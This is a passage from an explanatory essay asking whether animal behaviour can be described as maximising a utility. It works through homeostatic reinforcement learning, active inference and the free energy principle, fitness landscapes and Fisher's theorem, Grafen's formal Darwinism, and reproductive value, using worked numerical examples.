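The same drive can produce all three patterns. Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, simulated four-legged animals that learned to walk to red and blue food, each supplying a different nutrient. They kept the reward rule the same and varied only the metabolism. If the body used up both nutrients separately, the animal showed the first pattern. If it could convert a surplus of one nutrient into the other, the animal showed the second. If it immediately discarded one nutrient, so that the animal never had a deficit of it, the animal showed the third. Changing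 the weight of each nutrient in the drive could also change the pattern. To infer an animal's drive from what it eats, we therefore need to know how its body processes the food.

When needs affect each other, an animal may also do best by moving away from a set point for a while. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of fever, which moves body temperature away from normal but helps to clear an infection, so the total deviation over the whole illness is smaller. A sick animal that seeks warmth may therefore be minimising its long-term drive even though its temperature is already above normal.

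### What the theory has to assume

The theory assumes the set points, the shape of *D*, and an accurate estimate of what each outcome will do to the body. It doesn't explain why selection would have favoured these set points over others. When an animal behaves unexpectedly, we can often explain the behaviour by changing any one of these three assumptions.

To explain overeating, Keramati and Gutkin suggest that very tasty food earns a bonus *T* on top of the fall in drive. For a squared drive and meals of size *K*, they show that this has exactly the same effect as raising the set point by *T*/(2*K*). If each meal is 1 unit and the bonus is 4, an animal with a set point of 6 eats as if its set point were 8. It would also eat this way if its set point were 6 and it underestimated its reserves by 2 units. The animal makes the same choices under all three explanations, so telling them apart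 requires a measurement inside the animal.

The drive also rises smoothly through the lethal limit, so nothing in it marks the point of death. Keramati and Gutkin tried to show that this does no harm. They simulated an animal that knew nothing about which states were dangerous, started 30 units from its set point, and moved one unit at a time. It rarely went far in the wrong direction, because each step away was a punishment. In a million steps it never got more than 40 units from its set point. But when they simulated 100,000 animals for 1,500 steps each, the largest deviation was 61. With a lethal limit at 50, at least one would have died while learning. Such deaths are rare under the theory, but a real animal presumably needs some inherited fear as well.

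Keramati and Gutkin accept that the theory covers only rewards with a regulatory system behind them, which leaves out company and novelty. They also accept that parents sometimes sacrifice their own stability for their young. Juechems and Summerfield propose extending the theory to set points that people learn, for things like financial stability and moral worth. This may describe some human goals well, but if any goal can count as a set point, the theory can fit any behaviour and the triviality argument applies again. Hunger and thirst are better cases because physiologists can measure both the regulated variable and the hormones that regulate it.

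### From usual states to preferred ones

The free energy principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed, tries to do without separate assumptions about what an organism wants. It starts from the fact that living things stay within a small range of states. We expect to find a fish in water, to use an example from Friston and Ao (2011), in *Free Energy, Value, and Attractors*. From there the argument goes as follows:

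1. Over a long enough time, the share of time an organism spends in each state gives that state a probability *p*.
2. The surprisal of a state is −ln *p*. A state with a probability of 0.9 has a surprisal of about 0.1, and one with a probability of 0.001 has a surprisal of 6.9.
3. An organism that stays within its usual range keeps its average surprisal low.
4. Its actions therefore tend to lead to states with low surprisal.
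5. We can treat those states as the ones it prefers, with ln *p* as their utility.

*The free energy principle for action and perception* (2017) tries to clear up the confusion between surprisal and the feeling of surprise. A healthy animal's normal temperature has low surprisal whether or not the animal notices it.

An organism can't calculate surprisal directly, because it would have to consider every possible cause of what it senses. It can instead reduce a quantity called free energy,

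$$F = -\ln P(s\mid m) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[\,Q(x)\,\|\,P(x\mid s)\,\right].$$

Here *s* is what the organism senses, *m* is its model of the world, *x* is the hidden state of the world and *Q* is its current belief about *x*. The first term is the surprisal of the sensations. The second measures how far the belief is from the best one available given *s*. It is never negative, so free energy is never less than surprisal. Perception lowers the second term by improving the belief, and action lowers the first by changing what the organism senses. In active inference, the theory of behaviour based on this, a mammal at 35 °C warms up because its model predicts that it will be at 37 °C, and warming up makes the prediction true.

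Friston, Adams and Montague (2012), in *What is value*, present this as a way to avoid a circular explanation. If value is whatever behaviour maximises, saying that animals maximise value doesn't explain their behaviour. They replace the reward function with prior beliefs about which states the organism will occupy. But they also cite a theorem that different combinations of beliefs and costs can produce the same decisions. We had the same problem with the animal in the cold burrow. Moving the preferences into the beliefs removes one of the two unknowns by convention, but it doesn't help us find out which beliefs an animal has.

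Free energy alone also doesn't distinguish organisms from other stable things. In *Carving teleology at its joints*, Beni and Friston (2024) accept that we can describe even the weather as minimising free energy. They say a system has goals in the full sense only if its model includes the future consequences of its own actions, so that it can plan. This excludes the weather and presumably the marble in its bowl.

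Keramati and Gutkin suggest that the probability of finding an organism in state *H* is proportional to *e*<sup>−*D*(*H*)</sup>. Drive then equals surprisal plus a constant, and reward is an increase in log probability. For the animal with reserves of 2 and a set point of 6, a sure meal of 2 units gave a reward of 12, so its new state is *e*<sup>12</sup> (about 163,000) times more probable than its old one.

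If this is right, we could infer the drive's shape from how much time healthy animals spend at each level of reserves. A bell curve would mean that the drive is the square of the deviation, and other curves would mean other drives. We would no longer have to choose *n* and *m* to fit the animal's gambles, and could use the gambles to test the result.

### Matching is not maximising

Even if log probability measures preference, an organism that follows active inference doesn't simply maximise it. Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, worked out how the two are related. Let *C*(*s*) be the probability of state *s* in the organism's preferred distribution, and *Q*(*s*) the probability that it will be in *s* if it takes a certain action. If the organism can observe its state, it chooses the action with the lowest expected free energy,

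$$G = -\sum_s Q(s)\ln C(s) \;-\; H[Q].$$

The first term is the expected surprisal. The second, *H*[*Q*], is the entropy of the outcomes, which is larger when they are more varied. *G* is lowest when *Q* matches *C*.

Suppose a vole's preferred distribution is 70 per cent nest and 30 per cent meadow. If it only maximised log probability, it would always choose the nest, since ln 0.7 is greater than ln 0.3. Under active inference, the vole minimises expected free energy. This is 0.36 if it is certain to reach the nest, 1.20 if it is certain to reach the meadow, and 0 if it has a 70 per cent chance of the nest and a 30 per cent chance of the meadow, so it prefers the gamble to either certain outcome.

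No expected utility function can represent this preference, because the expected utility of a gamble always lies between the utilities of its best and worst outcomes. The preference violates independence, as did that of the animal with a risk budget. The entropy term causes the violation by giving the vole a reason to vary what happens to it as well as to reach good states.

Da Costa and colleagues show that the difference disappears as reward matters more to the organism. They make *C*(*s*) proportional to *e*<sup>β*R*(*s*)</sup>, where *R*(*s*) is an ordinary reward and β measures how strongly the organism cares about it. If β = 1 gives our vole its 70:30 split, β = 10 makes the nest about 4,800 times as probable as the meadow under *C*, and the vole should nearly always choose the nest. As β grows without limit, active inference becomes reward maximisation, with entropy used only to break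 ties.

Even then, the standard version gives the best action only when the organism plans one step ahead. It scores fixed sequences of actions, including ones that the organism would abandon after seeing the result of an earlier step. Suppose a vole can walk to a fork in the path, where it will see whether the owl is on the left or the right. If it follows either fixed sequence, "walk, then left" or "walk, then right", it has a 50 per cent chance of meeting the owl. But if it chooses after reaching the fork, it can safely take the path without the owl. Da Costa and colleagues prove that a newer, recursive version, which assumes that the organism will also choose well later, finds the best plan over any finite number of steps.

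The entropy term implies that choosers will give up some reward to keep their options open. *Cooperation and Social Rules Emerging From the Principle of Surprise Minimization* cites an experiment in which this tendency explained people's choices between two options better than utility maximisation did. The result supports the form of the equation, at least for people, but it doesn't show that the preferences in the equation come from how often people occupy each state.

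### The dark room

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, quoted in a review of *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, asks why organisms that avoid surprise don't find a dark, quiet room and stay there, since nothing in it would ever be unexpected. He concludes that there must be more to perception and action than reducing surprise.

The usual reply is that surprisal depends on the organism's model. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* distinguishes how varied an organism's sensations are from how improbable they are for that kind of organism. Sensations in a dark room vary little, but a mammal's inherited model gives a very low probability to starvation and dehydration, so its surprisal rises after a few hours there. The room might suit a different animal, and *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* gives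 the bat as an example.

This answers the objection, but only because the model already includes the animal's needs. Without them, the dark room problem can return. In a simulation in *Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)* (2024), if an agent prefers whatever is likely under its current model, it stays where it can predict what happens next. *FEPS* fixes this by changing the objective so that the agent also seeks information that would improve its model.

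Another reply is that animals leave a dark room because they optimistically expect something better outside. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* objects that an agent sitting in the dark is also doing what it expects to do, so optimism can't explain why one stays and the other goes. The animal leaves because it expects to be fed, and when it is hungry, this expectation functions as a set point.

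### Is the usual state the preferred one?

The more serious difficulty is inferring what state an organism wants to be in from the state it is usually in. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020) identifies an agent's preferences with the probability distribution that the agent returns to after a disturbance. But that distribution depends on the environment as well as on the animal. Suppose our animal with a set point of 6 lives where food is so scarce that its reserves are usually about 3. If we inferred its preferences from the time it spent in each state, we would conclude that it wanted reserves of 3 and predict that it would refuse extra food, when it would probably eat it.

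Rare events are also a problem if utility is log probability. If a salmon lives for four years and spends two weeks at its spawning ground, the probability of being there is about 0.01 and the log probability is −4.6. The log probability of being at sea is close to zero. By this measure, spawning is among the worst outcomes for a salmon, yet it swims a long way upstream to spawn. If the salmon matched the distribution instead of maximising log probability, it would spend about 1 per cent of its life at the spawning ground, but this wouldn't explain why that time comes at the end.

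A defender can answer that the beliefs concern whole paths, so a salmon expects to grow up in the sea and then return. Friston, Adams and Montague allow beliefs about paths, and count it as an advantage that such beliefs can produce circular movements, as in walking or handwriting, that no value function on states can describe. But then the theory describes the path the animal takes and adds that the animal expects to take it, instead of deriving a utility function from the states the animal occupies.

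The other answer is that the relevant probabilities come from the animal's evolved model, not its recent experience. This accounts for the hungry animal and fits the overeating that followed the Minnesota starvation experiment, which would be hard to explain if the men's preferences had followed their recent states. But we can't measure these probabilities by watching where the animal spends its time, so the proposed way of finding the drive's shape no longer works. We would have to infer the probabilities from the animal's choices or physiology, as we do with any other preference.

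Researchers often choose the probabilities to express what the agent wants. *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?* specifies good behaviour with a probability distribution over "desired states". *Decoding reward–curiosity conflict in decision-making from irrational behaviors* gives an agent a "desired probability" *P* of receiving a reward and sets the size of the reward at ln(*P*/(1 − *P*)). The reward is therefore worth 0 when *P* is 0.5 and about 2.2 when *P* is 0.9. *P* measures how much the agent wants the reward, so it can be high even if the agent rarely receives the reward.

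## Does natural selection climb a fitness gradient?

Describing an animal's set points and inherited expectations doesn't explain why it has those particular ones. The usual explanation is natural selection, which is popularly pictured as a maximiser. In this picture, a population climbs a hill whose height represents fitness, moving further up with each generation. If this picture were accurate, fitness would be an obvious candidate for the utility function of living things.

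### Two surfaces

The picture comes from the geneticist Sewall Wright. Each point on Wright's landscape is a set of gene frequencies that a population could have, and the height is the population's mean fitness. In 1944 the palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson redrew it with traits such as body size in place of genes, and Russell Lande worked out the mathematics of Simpson's version in the 1970s. Arnold, Pfrender and Jones (2001), in *The adaptive landscape as a conceptual bridge between micro- and macroevolution*, warn against confusing these landscapes with the surface that relates an individual's traits to its fitness. Averaging that individual surface over every member of the population gives Lande's landscape.

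The two surfaces can peak in different places. Suppose birds with bills of 8 or 12 mm raise 3 young, because each size suits a common kind of seed. Birds with 10 mm bills raise 1, birds with 6 or 14 mm bills raise none, and fitness changes linearly between these sizes. If a quarter of a population has 8 mm bills, half has 10 mm and a quarter has 12 mm, its mean fitness is 2. Shifting every bill by 2 mm in either direction lowers the mean to 1.75. For a population with this much variation, the landscape peaks at an average bill of 10 mm, even though a bird with a 10 mm bill raises fewer young than one with an 8 or 12 mm bill.

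### Selection gradients

Biologists measure the slope with a selection gradient, β. LibreTexts' *The Response of Multiple Traits to Selection* defines it as the change in fitness when one trait changes and the others stay the same. Fitness here usually means relative fitness, an animal's fitness divided by the population's mean. In the earlier example of body temperature, fitness rose by 0.4 young per degree and averaged about 2.1 young, so β is about 0.19 per degree.

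The condition that other traits stay the same matters because warmer animals might also be larger, and their size might be what helps them. Svensson (2023) describes how Lande and Stevan Arnold dealt with this by using regression to estimate selection on several traits at once from the fitness of individual animals in the field. If the traits follow a normal distribution, the gradients also give the slope of the logarithm of mean fitness at the population's current position.

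The slope alone doesn't determine how a population will change, because offspring have to inherit the differences, and genes often affect more than one trait. Lande's equation for the change in the average traits over one generation is

$$\Delta \bar z = G\beta.$$

*G* is a matrix with the heritable variance of each trait on its diagonal and the heritable covariances between traits elsewhere. (Strictly, these are the additive parts, which come from summing the effects of separate genes.)

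Suppose trait 1 is how fast voles run and trait 2 is how much fat they store for winter. Both help them survive, but genes that make voles fatter tend to make them slower. With each trait in suitable units, let

$$G=\begin{pmatrix}1&-0.8\\-0.8&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \beta=\begin{pmatrix}0.5\\1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The change in speed is 1 × 0.5 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.3, and the change in fat is −0.8 × 0.5 + 1 × 1 = 0.6. The voles get slower, although a faster vole with the same amount of fat would do better. Mean fitness still rises. To a first approximation, its logarithm changes by

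$$\beta^{T}G\beta = 0.5\times(-0.3)+1\times 0.6 = 0.45.$$

That is a lot for one generation. If the gradients were a tenth as large, speed would fall by 0.03 and mean fitness would rise by about half a per cent.

This sum can't be negative, whatever the gradients, because *G* consists of variances and covariances. So if each combination of traits has a constant fitness, selection moves the population uphill, though usually not by the steepest route. Arnold and colleagues explain that the path is generally curved, and straight only if the gradient lines up with one of the main directions of heritable variation.

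An observer who saw only that the voles were getting slower might conclude that slowness was good for them. If the observer also knew *G*, they could solve the equation for the gradients and get 0.5 and 1. This is close to what engineers do in inverse optimal control, and it also needs an outside assumption, that *G* stayed the same while the population changed.

If selection acts on one trait with a single fixed fitness peak and constant heritability, the population's average trait value moves towards the peak at a rate proportional to its distance from the peak. A cooling body approaches the temperature of its surroundings in the same way. Mean fitness is then like a Lyapunov function with its sign changed, because it rises as the population approaches the peak.

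### What Fisher proved

In 1930 the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher published what he called the fundamental theorem of natural selection. It equates the rate of increase in fitness with the genetic variance in fitness. A variance can't be negative, so many biologists took the theorem to mean that mean fitness never falls, and then found counterexamples. In 1972 George Price argued that Fisher had meant only part of the change. Birch, in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, gives the modern statement for separate generations:

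$$\Delta_F \bar W=\frac{\sigma_A^2}{\bar W}.$$

Here $\bar W$ is mean fitness. We give each gene variant an average effect, chosen so that adding up the effects of an animal's variants predicts its fitness as closely as possible. The additive variance, σ<sub>A</sub>², is the variance of those predictions. The left-hand side is the change in mean fitness that the new gene frequencies would cause if the average effects stayed the same.

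An example with voles that clone themselves shows why that "if" matters. Half the voles leave 0.5 offspring each and half leave 1.5, so the mean is 1 and the variance is 0.25. In the next generation, three-quarters of the voles are of the more fertile type. If both types kept their old fitness, the mean would rise to 1.25, an increase equal to the variance, as the theorem requires. But if the field can feed only a fixed number of voles, the mean must stay at 1, and the two types now leave 0.4 and 1.2 offspring each. Lehmann and Rousset (2014), in *Fitness, inclusive fitness, and optimization*, make the same point about any population of constant size, where worsening competition exactly cancels the increase in Fisher's theorem.

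So Fisher's theorem doesn't imply that mean fitness rises, or that a population will reach a peak. Some biologists still take the quantity in the theorem to be the part of the change in mean fitness that selection causes. Birch disagrees, because selection changes gene frequencies, which often changes the genes' average effects on fitness. Okasha has suggested that the theorem describes selection acting in a constant environment, if "environment" includes the other genes that each gene meets. Birch replies that when genes interact, selection can't act without changing the environment in this sense. The theorem would then show only that mean fitness rises when nothing prevents it from rising.

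### Where mean fitness falls

Mean fitness can fall even when selection works exactly as it should. Suppose animals meet in random pairs and play a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which the payoffs are numbers of offspring. Two cooperators get 3 each, and two defectors get 1 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. If a proportion *p* of the population cooperates, then

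$$W_C=3p,\qquad W_D=1+4p,\qquad \bar W=1+3p-p^2.$$

Defectors always do better than cooperators, by 1 + *p*. But mean fitness is higher when there are more cooperators, so it falls as defectors spread.

| Proportion cooperating | Cooperator's fitness | Defector's fitness | Mean fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.97 | 4.96 | 2.99 |
| 0.50 | 1.50 | 3.00 | 2.25 |
| 0.10 | 0.30 | 1.40 | 1.29 |
| 0 | – | 1.00 | 1.00 |

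If offspring copy their parents' behaviour and the population starts with 99 per cent cooperators, defectors are in the majority after nine generations. Selection eventually takes the population from nearly the highest possible mean fitness to the lowest. At the end, each animal is still doing the best it can given what the others do, because a lone cooperator would get nothing. So if fitness is a utility function here, it belongs to the individual animals and not to the population.

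Lande's result that selection moves a population uphill doesn't apply here because fitness in this game is frequency-dependent: it depends on how common each type is. Frequency dependence can also leave a population at the bottom of a valley. If most birds have bills suited to the same seeds, they compete with each other, and a bird with a slightly larger or smaller bill may do better than any of them. Birch describes models in which selection first brings a population to such a valley and then splits it in two.

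Sometimes the population never settles. Suppose there are three types, rock, paper and scissors, and an animal leaves 3 offspring if it wins, 2 if it draws and 1 if it loses. When rock is common, paper spreads. Once paper is common, scissors spreads, and then rock spreads again. The two animals in each encounter always leave 4 offspring between them, so mean fitness is always 2. The fitness landscape is therefore flat, but selection keeps the population moving. As with the body's daily rhythms, no function of the current state could rise all the way round the cycle. Birch cites a 1996 study by Barry Sinervo and Curtis Lively, who found this rock-paper-scissors pattern in male side-blotched lizards with three throat colours.

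The individual animals in this game need not have circular preferences. If nearly all the others are rock, the best thing to be is paper, then rock, then scissors, which is an ordinary ranking. This ranking changes from generation to generation because the animal's circumstances change.

Genetics can also lower mean fitness when fitness doesn't depend on frequency. Suppose an animal has one copy of each of two genes, and its fitness is 1 if it has the variants AB or ab, but 0.5 if it has a mixed pair, Ab or aB. A population that is half AB and half ab has a mean fitness of 1. If the animals mate at random and the two genes are inherited independently, a quarter of the offspring get a mixed pair, and mean fitness falls to 0.875. In Patrick Moran's 1964 two-gene model, mean fitness falls over time and the population settles far from any fitness peak. This problem is less serious than frequency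 dependence because, according to Arnold and colleagues, it can be met by assuming weak selection and weak linkage between the genes.

Chance differences in who breeds can also move a population downhill, especially if it is small. This genetic drift occasionally carries a population across a valley to another peak, though that usually takes a long time if the population is large or the valley is deep. Mutation supplies the variation that selection needs, but many mutations are harmful. Drift and mutation are lesser objections to the hill-climbing picture, because a population can slip occasionally and still climb overall. The main objection is that selection itself can lead downhill, as it does in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

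### Grafen's defence

The biologist Alan Grafen thinks this debate is about the wrong quantity. When biologists say a bird maximises its fitness, they mean it has the best of the traits or behaviours available to it. Grafen (2008), in *The simplest formal argument for fitness optimization*, points out that mean fitness is a property of populations, and that the options in Wright's picture are sets of gene frequencies, which no bird can choose between. In his view, models in which mean fitness falls therefore don't count against the claim that a bird maximises its fitness.

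Grafen's project, which he calls formal Darwinism, starts from Price's equation for the change in a gene's frequency. In its simplest form, with fair inheritance, this is

$$\Delta \bar p=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(p_i,w_i)}{\bar w},$$

where *p*<sub>*i*</sub> is the gene's frequency in individual *i* and *w*<sub>*i*</sub> measures that individual's reproductive success. In the cloning voles, the covariance between being the fertile type and leaving offspring was 0.25, and that type duly went from 50 to 75 per cent. Grafen then sets up a separate problem, borrowed from economics, in which an individual picks the option with the highest value from a set of feasible ones. He proves links between the two:

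- If every individual has the best feasible option, selection changes no gene's expected frequency, and no feasible mutant would spread. The converse also holds.
- If all individuals fall equally short of the best, no gene changes in expected frequency, but some feasible mutant would spread.
- If individuals differ in how well they do, each gene's expected change equals its covariance with the value being maximised.

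When success depends partly on luck, the value is the expected ratio of an individual's number of offspring to the population's mean in the same conditions. (Grafen counts successful gametes, the sperm or eggs that become offspring.) Suppose good and bad summers are equally likely, and the average vole leaves 4 young in a good summer and 1 in a bad one. A vole that leaves 6 in a good summer and 0.5 in a bad one averages 3.25 young, but its relative success is 1.5 in the good summer and 0.5 in the bad one, an average of 1. A vole that leaves 4 in a good summer and 1.2 in a bad one averages 2.6 young, but its relative success averages 1.1, so selection favours it. A vole born in a bad summer counts four times as much as one born in a good summer because it makes up a larger share of its generation.

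This has the form of an expected utility, provided that the outcome includes the kind of summer as well as the number of young. This value is more tightly defined than the utility in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. We can multiply that utility by any positive number, but Okasha and Paternotte (2014) show in *Adaptation, Fitness and the Selection-Optimality Links* that the third link lets us only add a constant. The value is also the same for every trait, so Grafen expects an animal's liver, heart and brain to work as if towards a common goal, at least where their genes share one pattern of inheritance.

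The assumptions are strong. The simplest version has no mutation and no classes such as male and female, and one animal's behaviour can't affect another's reproduction. All the animals must also face the same problem. Lightning may kill one vole and spare another, but each must have had the same chance of being hit. Grafen has relaxed some of these assumptions elsewhere, including in a paper where the value becomes inclusive fitness, which also counts effects on relatives. Birch considers frequency dependence, where an option's fitness depends on how common it is, largely unsolved. One proposal is to treat the current population as part of the environment, but then the best option can change whenever the population does.

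### What the links leave out

The critics mostly accept Grafen's proofs but question what follows from them. Okasha and Paternotte note that the links he proves hold even in a world where genetics constantly prevents animals from reaching the best option, so the links can't justify assuming that animals usually reach it.

Sickle-cell anaemia is the standard example. Suppose that, in a region with malaria, people with no copies of the sickle-cell gene have a fitness of 0.9, people with one copy have 1, and people with two copies have 0.2. With random mating, the population settles where one gene copy in nine is the sickle-cell variant. Mean fitness is then about 0.91, the highest possible at any gene frequency. But only about 20 per cent of people have the fittest phenotype, because people with one sickle-cell copy can pass on either variant to their children.

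The sickle-cell case is consistent with the third link, even though people differ in fitness and no gene is changing in frequency, because Grafen counts selection on any possible gene, including imaginary ones. A gene that protected against malaria without causing anaemia would spread. Birch argues that counting imaginary genes makes the links different from what biologists normally mean by equilibrium. A population can be stable without everyone having the best phenotype. If everyone had one copy of the sickle-cell gene, everyone would have the best phenotype, but the population wouldn't be stable, because only half of their children would have exactly one copy. Rock–paper–scissors is also compatible with the links, because the genes that go with higher fitness are spreading at every moment, even though the population keeps cycling.

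Lehmann and Rousset ask what individuals would be maximising when they affect each other. If the effects simply add up, so that helping reduces an animal's offspring by the same number whatever the other animal does, what they maximise is still clear. The effects don't add up in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where defecting gains 2 offspring against a cooperator but 1 against a defector. For traits that vary continuously, biologists can often still construct a function whose peak is where evolution stops, but it may not correspond to the animal's fitness or to any other recognisable quantity. Lehmann and Rousset also object to Grafen's treatment of relatives, because the value depends on the make-up of a parental population that Grafen assumes rather than predicts.

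Grafen says that the results don't state when we should expect a population of optimal individuals. Gardner (2019), in *The agent concept is a scientific tool*, similarly argues that Fisher's theorem was never meant to predict perfect adaptation. Gardner thinks it identifies the organism as the agent and fitness as the organism's goal. *Samir Okasha's Philosophy* (Veit, 2021) quotes Okasha's reply that Gardner is reading his own agenda into Fisher. Gardner's argument from practice is better. Biologists use the best option to predict how a trait should vary between species or conditions, and this can work even if no animal ever reaches it.

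Peter Hammerstein's "streetcar theory" is meant to supply what the links leave out. In this theory, an evolving population is like a streetcar that makes temporary stops, staying at each until a mutation removes the genetic obstacle. At the final stop, every individual does as well as it can given what the others do. For sickle-cell anaemia, reaching the final stop would require something like the imaginary gene that protects without harming. Birch accepts this argument only if the environment stays the same for long enough and the right mutations are possible, and no theorem can guarantee either. Birch would instead start from traits that seem close to the best available and ask which past conditions made that possible. This approach is sensible, but it requires establishing the selection reading separately for each trait.

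### From a gradient to a preference

Even where natural selection does climb a fitness gradient, the gradient doesn't describe what any animal wants. In *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, Wilson reviews Okasha's book of the same name, which distinguishes treating an organism as an agent from treating natural selection as one. A fitness gradient is a comparison between members of a population, whereas a preference concerns one organism's options. For example, voles with longer fur may raise more young, but voles don't choose how long their fur is.

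The trait has to be a rule for choosing. Suppose voles differ in the coldest burrow they will accept, and those that insist on warmer burrows raise more young. This difference must also be heritable. If a vole's standards depend only on the burrow it grew up in, selection among the parents won't make the next generation any choosier.

Natural selection also takes time. If the heritable variance in the threshold is 0.5 and the gradient is 0.1 per degree, the average threshold rises by 0.05 °C per generation, so going from 8 to 12 °C takes 80 generations. The environment has to stay much the same throughout. If the winters become mild, a warm burrow may no longer be worth the extra searching. Other voles are part of the environment too, and when every vole wants one of the few warm burrows, a vole that accepts a cooler one may do better.

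If all this goes well, the voles end up refusing a burrow at 8 °C and accepting one at 12 °C. We could describe that choice with a utility function, but it would be a function of burrow temperature, not number of young. It would also have only two values, like the one for Simon's forager. For the voles to rank 14 °C above 12 °C, some would also have to inherit a tendency to compare two burrows and take the warmer, and they would have to leave more young than voles that take the first acceptable burrow.

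## Measuring an action by its effect on future reproduction

A vole choosing a burrow also has to weigh the benefit of a warmer one against the food it could have eaten while searching and the risk of meeting an owl. Biologists can compare all of these by their effect on the animal's reproductive value, which is the strongest candidate for a utility function based on fitness. Reproductive value ranks every state the animal can be in, and because it also measures how much better one state is than another, it can rank gambles too.

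McNamara, Houston and Collins, in *Optimality Models in Behavioural Biology*, define *V*(*x*, *t*) as the expected number of surviving offspring that an animal in state *x* produces from time *t* onwards. If it takes action *u* now and the best available actions afterwards, it can expect

$$H(x,t;u)=B(x,t;u)+E_u\left[V(x',t+1)\right],$$

and its reproductive value comes from the best action:

$$V(x,t)=\max_u H(x,t;u).$$

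*B* is the expected number of surviving offspring from this step alone, and *x′* is the animal's next state, which may depend on luck. A dead animal has a value of zero. The two terms correspond to the direct and indirect contributions to reproductive success that *A framework for the functional analysis of behaviour* (Houston and McNamara, 1988) distinguishes. An action contributes indirectly by changing the animal's state. Eating a seed produces no young, so all its value is indirect.

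Because *V* is on both sides of the equation, we have to start from a time when we already know it. For a bird that stops feeding at dusk, we could set this terminal value to zero if its reserves are too low to last the night, and to the same positive number otherwise. The recursion then gives the best action one step before dusk, then two steps before, and so on back to dawn.

### A bird before dusk

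Suppose a bird needs at least 5 units of reserves at dusk to survive the night. At each choice, it can take a certain meal of 2 units or a gamble with an equal chance of 0 or 4 units. For simplicity, assume it uses none of its reserves during the day, and let *V* be its chance of surviving the night.

| Reserves | Best action with one choice left | Chance of survival | Best action with two choices left | Chance of survival |
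|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Either | 0% | Either | 50% |
| 1 | Gamble | 50% | Sure meal | 100% |
| 2 | Gamble | 50% | Sure meal | 100% |
| 3 | Sure meal | 100% | Either | 100% |

With reserves of 2 and one choice left, a bird that takes the sure meal reaches 4 and dies in the night, while the gamble gives it an even chance of surviving. But the squared drive from Keramati and Gutkin's theory, with its set point at 6, gives the sure meal a reward of 12 and the gamble 8, so a bird that followed the drive would take the meal and die. The two proposed utility functions therefore rank the two choices differently.

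With two choices left, the same bird should take the sure meal twice and reach 6. A reward that depends only on reserves before and after a meal can't produce this switch, because it scores the two meals the same way at both times. Making the drive drop suddenly at 5 would only restate the terminal value. In the table, the squared drive gives the wrong choice only for a hungry bird with one choice left. It may therefore be a good approximation for most of the day. To tell the two apart, an experimenter would have to test birds that were running out of time.

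### Food, danger and song

For activities that go on continuously, McNamara and Houston worked out a rule in terms of rates. If a way of feeding brings in energy at a rate γ and carries a risk *M* of being killed per unit of time, the animal should choose the option with the highest

$$\gamma\,\frac{\partial V}{\partial x}-MV.$$

The first term is the rate at which food adds to reproductive value, and the second is the rate at which danger reduces it. For an activity such as singing to attract a mate, we can add the young it is expected to produce directly.

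The three birds in the table have the same three options. The numbers are invented and rather extreme. The lean bird can expect 3 young, and each unit of energy adds 0.5 to that number. The well-fed bird can expect 4, and each unit adds 0.2. The third bird, which woke with more fat than it needs, can expect 5, and each unit adds only 0.02.

| Option, per hour | Lean bird | Well-fed bird | Bird with a surplus |
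|---|---|---|---|
| Open patch: 3 units of food, 10% risk of death | 1.20 | 0.20 | −0.44 |
| Sheltered patch: 2 units of food, 2% risk | 0.94 | 0.32 | −0.06 |
| Singing: costs 1 unit, 2% risk, adds 0.3 young | −0.26 | 0.02 | 0.18 |

All three birds are maximising the same thing, but each does something different. Dividing *V* by the value of a unit of energy gives the loss from death measured in food, which is 6 units for the lean bird and 20 for the well-fed one. The animal that counted death as a loss of 100 units used a fixed figure, whereas reproductive value gives a reason for the figure and makes it depend on the animal's condition.

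McNamara and Houston used a model of this kind to explain why birds sing at dawn and dusk. Food is unpredictable, so a male builds up his reserves well before dusk and can then sing until dark. Night temperatures are also unpredictable, so he stores enough for a cold night and usually wakes with some left over, which he uses to sing. The model produces both choruses even if singing is equally likely to attract a female at any hour.

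McNamara and colleagues also describe models of winter fat. Fat protects a small bird from starving, but a heavier bird uses more energy in flight and probably escapes predators less easily. Under the best strategy, far fewer birds starve than are killed by predators, because selection balances the effects of a little more fat on the two risks, not the total number of deaths from each. An observer who counted dead birds would therefore underestimate how much the threat of starvation affects the birds' behaviour. More food can also increase starvation. If a poor but safe feeding place improves slightly, animals may spend so much more time there that they eat less overall.

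The survival limits discussed earlier did not specify which date an animal should try to survive to. A bird in winter should try to survive until the breeding season. McNamara and colleagues show that the exact date matters little when the end of winter is far enough away, which for a small bird usually means about two weeks. The value of one level of reserves relative to another then hardly depends on the time remaining or on the terminal values. Measuring actions by their effect on future reproduction also resolves the difficulty with Pacific salmon. If a salmon has almost no chance of breeding again, its life after spawning has almost no reproductive value, so it loses little by dying.

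Counting offspring is a simplification. High-ranking female hyenas have more young than low-ranking ones, and their daughters tend to inherit their rank, so even the number of grandchildren can be misleading. The general definition counts descendants far into the future. In a population that grows by 10 per cent a year, an offspring born now counts as much as 1.1 born next year, because it can start reproducing sooner. This gives a reason for animals to discount the future, whereas the drive theory had to assume that they do.

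### Many costs, one behaviour

In *The common currency for behavioral decisions* (1986), McNamara and Houston used the example of a small bird in winter. They found that even if the bird behaves as well as possible, many different cost functions fit its behaviour, so we can't tell from the behaviour alone which one it is minimising.

We can see why by taking any cost function that fits and any function φ of state and time, and adding to the cost of each step the expected change in φ over that step. When we add up the steps, the intermediate values of φ cancel, leaving only the first and the last. If φ is zero at the end, the total cost of every strategy from the same starting state changes by the same amount. The best strategy therefore stays the best, even though the costs of individual actions may look completely different.

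McNamara and Houston single out one of these functions, which they call the canonical cost. It is the expected future reproduction that the animal loses by taking action *u* now, if it behaves optimally afterwards:

$$C(x,t;u)=V(x,t)-H(x,t;u).$$

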